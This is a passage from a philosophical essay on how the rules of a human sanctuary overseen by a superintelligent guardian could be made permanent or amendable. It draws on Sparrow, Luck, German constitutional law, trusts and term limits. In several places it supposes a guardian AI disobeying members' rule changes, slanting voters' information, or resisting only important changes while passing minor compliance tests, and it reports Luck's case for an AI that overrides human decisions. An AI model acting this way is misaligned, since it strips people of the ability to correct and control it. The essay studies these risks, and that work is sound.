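A permanent promise needs an enforcer. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a benevolent one is not enough. He draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider what the other wants. A kind owner may give a dog the run of the house, but can take that freedom away at any time.

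In Sparrow's view, citizens can live freely under a government because they can contest its decisions and, as a last resort, overthrow it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. Suppose Ruth keeps her implant because the guardian is lenient. She has her home only as long as the guardian stays lenient, and she may start to watch what she says near its cameras. Ruth would fail Pettit's "eyeball test", which requires that people be able to look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

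Sparrow also considers an AI that never wants to harm anyone. He argues that it would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. Only an AI that was unable to act against human interests would leave people free, and he doubts that anyone could build one. Trying to make its motives permanent would also make it more likely that its idea of human interests came to differ from what people themselves believed. He concludes that people should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

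If the founders of a reserve let the guardian change the rules, members depend on the guardian's will, but if they make the rules permanent, they bind people who never agreed to them, including Tess's grandchildren and the sisters with the caps.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, thinks people should accept some domination. He imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to wipe out alien civilisations to protect its luxury. He thinks an AI that could stop this would be better than one that could not, so people should want as much freedom as is compatible with being stopped for the right reasons. He compares such an AI to parents, who rightly dominate their children. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call this approach highly problematic if people understand how the AI works, and more so if they don't.

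Luck's argument works for the vote to expel disabled people, which a good guardian would block. But in his example he stipulates that the AI's reasons are right, and Ruth could not check whether a real guardian's reasons were right. The guardian would also treat members as children all their lives, whereas real children grow up and leave their parents' control. Luck himself is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of master.

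The founders could instead let members change the rules and order the guardian to follow the changed rules. The guardian could still disobey, and a majority could still impose rules on a minority, so both sides of the dilemma would remain in a weaker form. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree, so reducing it is still worthwhile.

### What constitutions and trusts have tried

Germany has tried to make some rules permanent. The drafters of its 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, had seen the Nazis dismantle democracy by largely legal means. Article 79(3) therefore forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, or abolish the division of the country into states. Parliament has amended other parts of the Basic Law more than 60 times.

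Germany's protected principles make its basic duties to people permanent but leave membership to ordinary law. For most of the twentieth century, children became citizens almost entirely by descent, but since 2000 many children born in Germany to foreign parents have been citizens too. A reserve with a permanent definition of "human" would do roughly the reverse, because it would fix who belongs.

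Courts still have to interpret rules that can never be changed, and judges may disagree about what those rules forbid. In 1970 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that allowed secret surveillance without an ordinary appeal to the courts, while three judges thought it violated Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, which protects certain principles from amendment. The Basic Law also allows the German people to replace it with a constitution they freely adopt, though lawyers disagree about whether a new one could drop the protected principles.

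Most constitutions do not last long enough for permanence to matter. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, found that those written since 1789 had a typical lifespan of 19 years. Constitutions lasted longer if they were easier to amend, involved more groups and went into more detail. When a coup, revolution or peaceful replacement ended a constitution, any clauses that were supposed to be permanent ended with it. A guardian could prevent all three, so history offers no close example of life under a rule that really cannot change.

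Property owners have also tried to control the distant future. English judges limited them with the rule against perpetuities, which other common-law countries inherited. Broadly, a gift must take effect, if it ever does, within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the owner made it. Ruth could leave her house to Owen for life and then to Tess's first child to reach 21, but not to the first descendant born after 2500.

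The rule sets its time limit by human lifetimes, so the limit might never expire if Owen's upload counted as a life. England has since replaced lifetimes with a fixed period of 125 years for most new trusts. South Dakota abolished its rule in 1983, and other American states followed, partly to attract rich families' trust business.

Charitable trusts may last forever, but a court can redirect their money if the original purpose becomes impossible or impractical. A sanctuary for all humans resembles a charity more than a family trust. Its founders could follow the charity model by making the sanctuary permanent and giving a human court the power to revise how it works.

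### Ways to let members amend the boundary

Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should lapse after 19 years. He took the figure from mortality tables, which showed that half the adults alive at any time would be dead within that period. If nobody in a reserve aged and few people left, the first rules could stand for centuries under his reasoning.

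Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws expire unless legislators renew them, perhaps after 20 years or after a set amount of computation. Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, started with temporary agreements, which helped to bring in countries other than the United States. In a reserve, outsiders could abuse an expiry date by waiting until members were weak or by blocking the renewal vote. Limits on members, such as a ban on implants, should therefore have an expiry date, but the ban on outsiders taking their land should not. A review is safer than an expiry date because the old terms continue if talks fail. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years and is still in force.

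Fourteen American states regularly ask voters whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution. New York asks every 20 years, and its voters have said no each time since 1957. A scheduled vote lets reformers raise a question without the rulers' permission. In a reserve, however, a majority could use the vote to expel an unpopular minority, and a guardian could slant what voters hear. Requiring two votes several years apart would give people time to recover from a panic, but it would not help if the guardian controlled their information throughout.

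Founders could make the right to leave and its terms permanent but let members revise the definition of "human". The founders would then not have to predict technologies such as the sisters' caps, and anyone who disliked a new definition could leave with money and somewhere to go. A hostile majority could abuse this by narrowing the definition until Ruth no longer qualified, then using her right to leave to justify excluding her.

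Members could protect status already held by applying every new definition only to future applicants. The US Constitution gives states a similar protection, since no amendment may take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The reserve could still restrict a member who made himself dangerous, for example by ordering him to switch off a device, without removing him from the register. Existing members could abuse the rule by keeping their own places while shutting out everyone else. The protection would also have to cover members' children, because a rule like Canada's second-generation cut-off can shrink a community without taking status from anyone who already has it.

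According to *Paper summary*, Tyler John and William MacAskill propose an upper house to represent future generations, and legislation would have to pass both houses. *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability* proposes a futures assembly with incentives to promote future people's interests. A reserve could create a similar chamber, with some seats for teenagers chosen by lot and others for people who had left.

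Leavers know what life outside is like, but they don't have to live with the results of their votes. An Ex could pay them to open the boundary, or copy them to gain more votes. Parents might tell their children how to vote. The chamber would be safer if it could veto rules that made leaving or returning harder but could not admit outsiders. All the copies of one leaver would share a single vote.

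None of these designs works if the guardian ignores the result. Members could test the guardian every few years by amending an unimportant rule, such as the opening hours at the boundary, and seeing whether it complies. A guardian that planned to resist only important changes would pass that test, so members would also need to make important changes to the boundary from time to time, starting with ones they could reverse.
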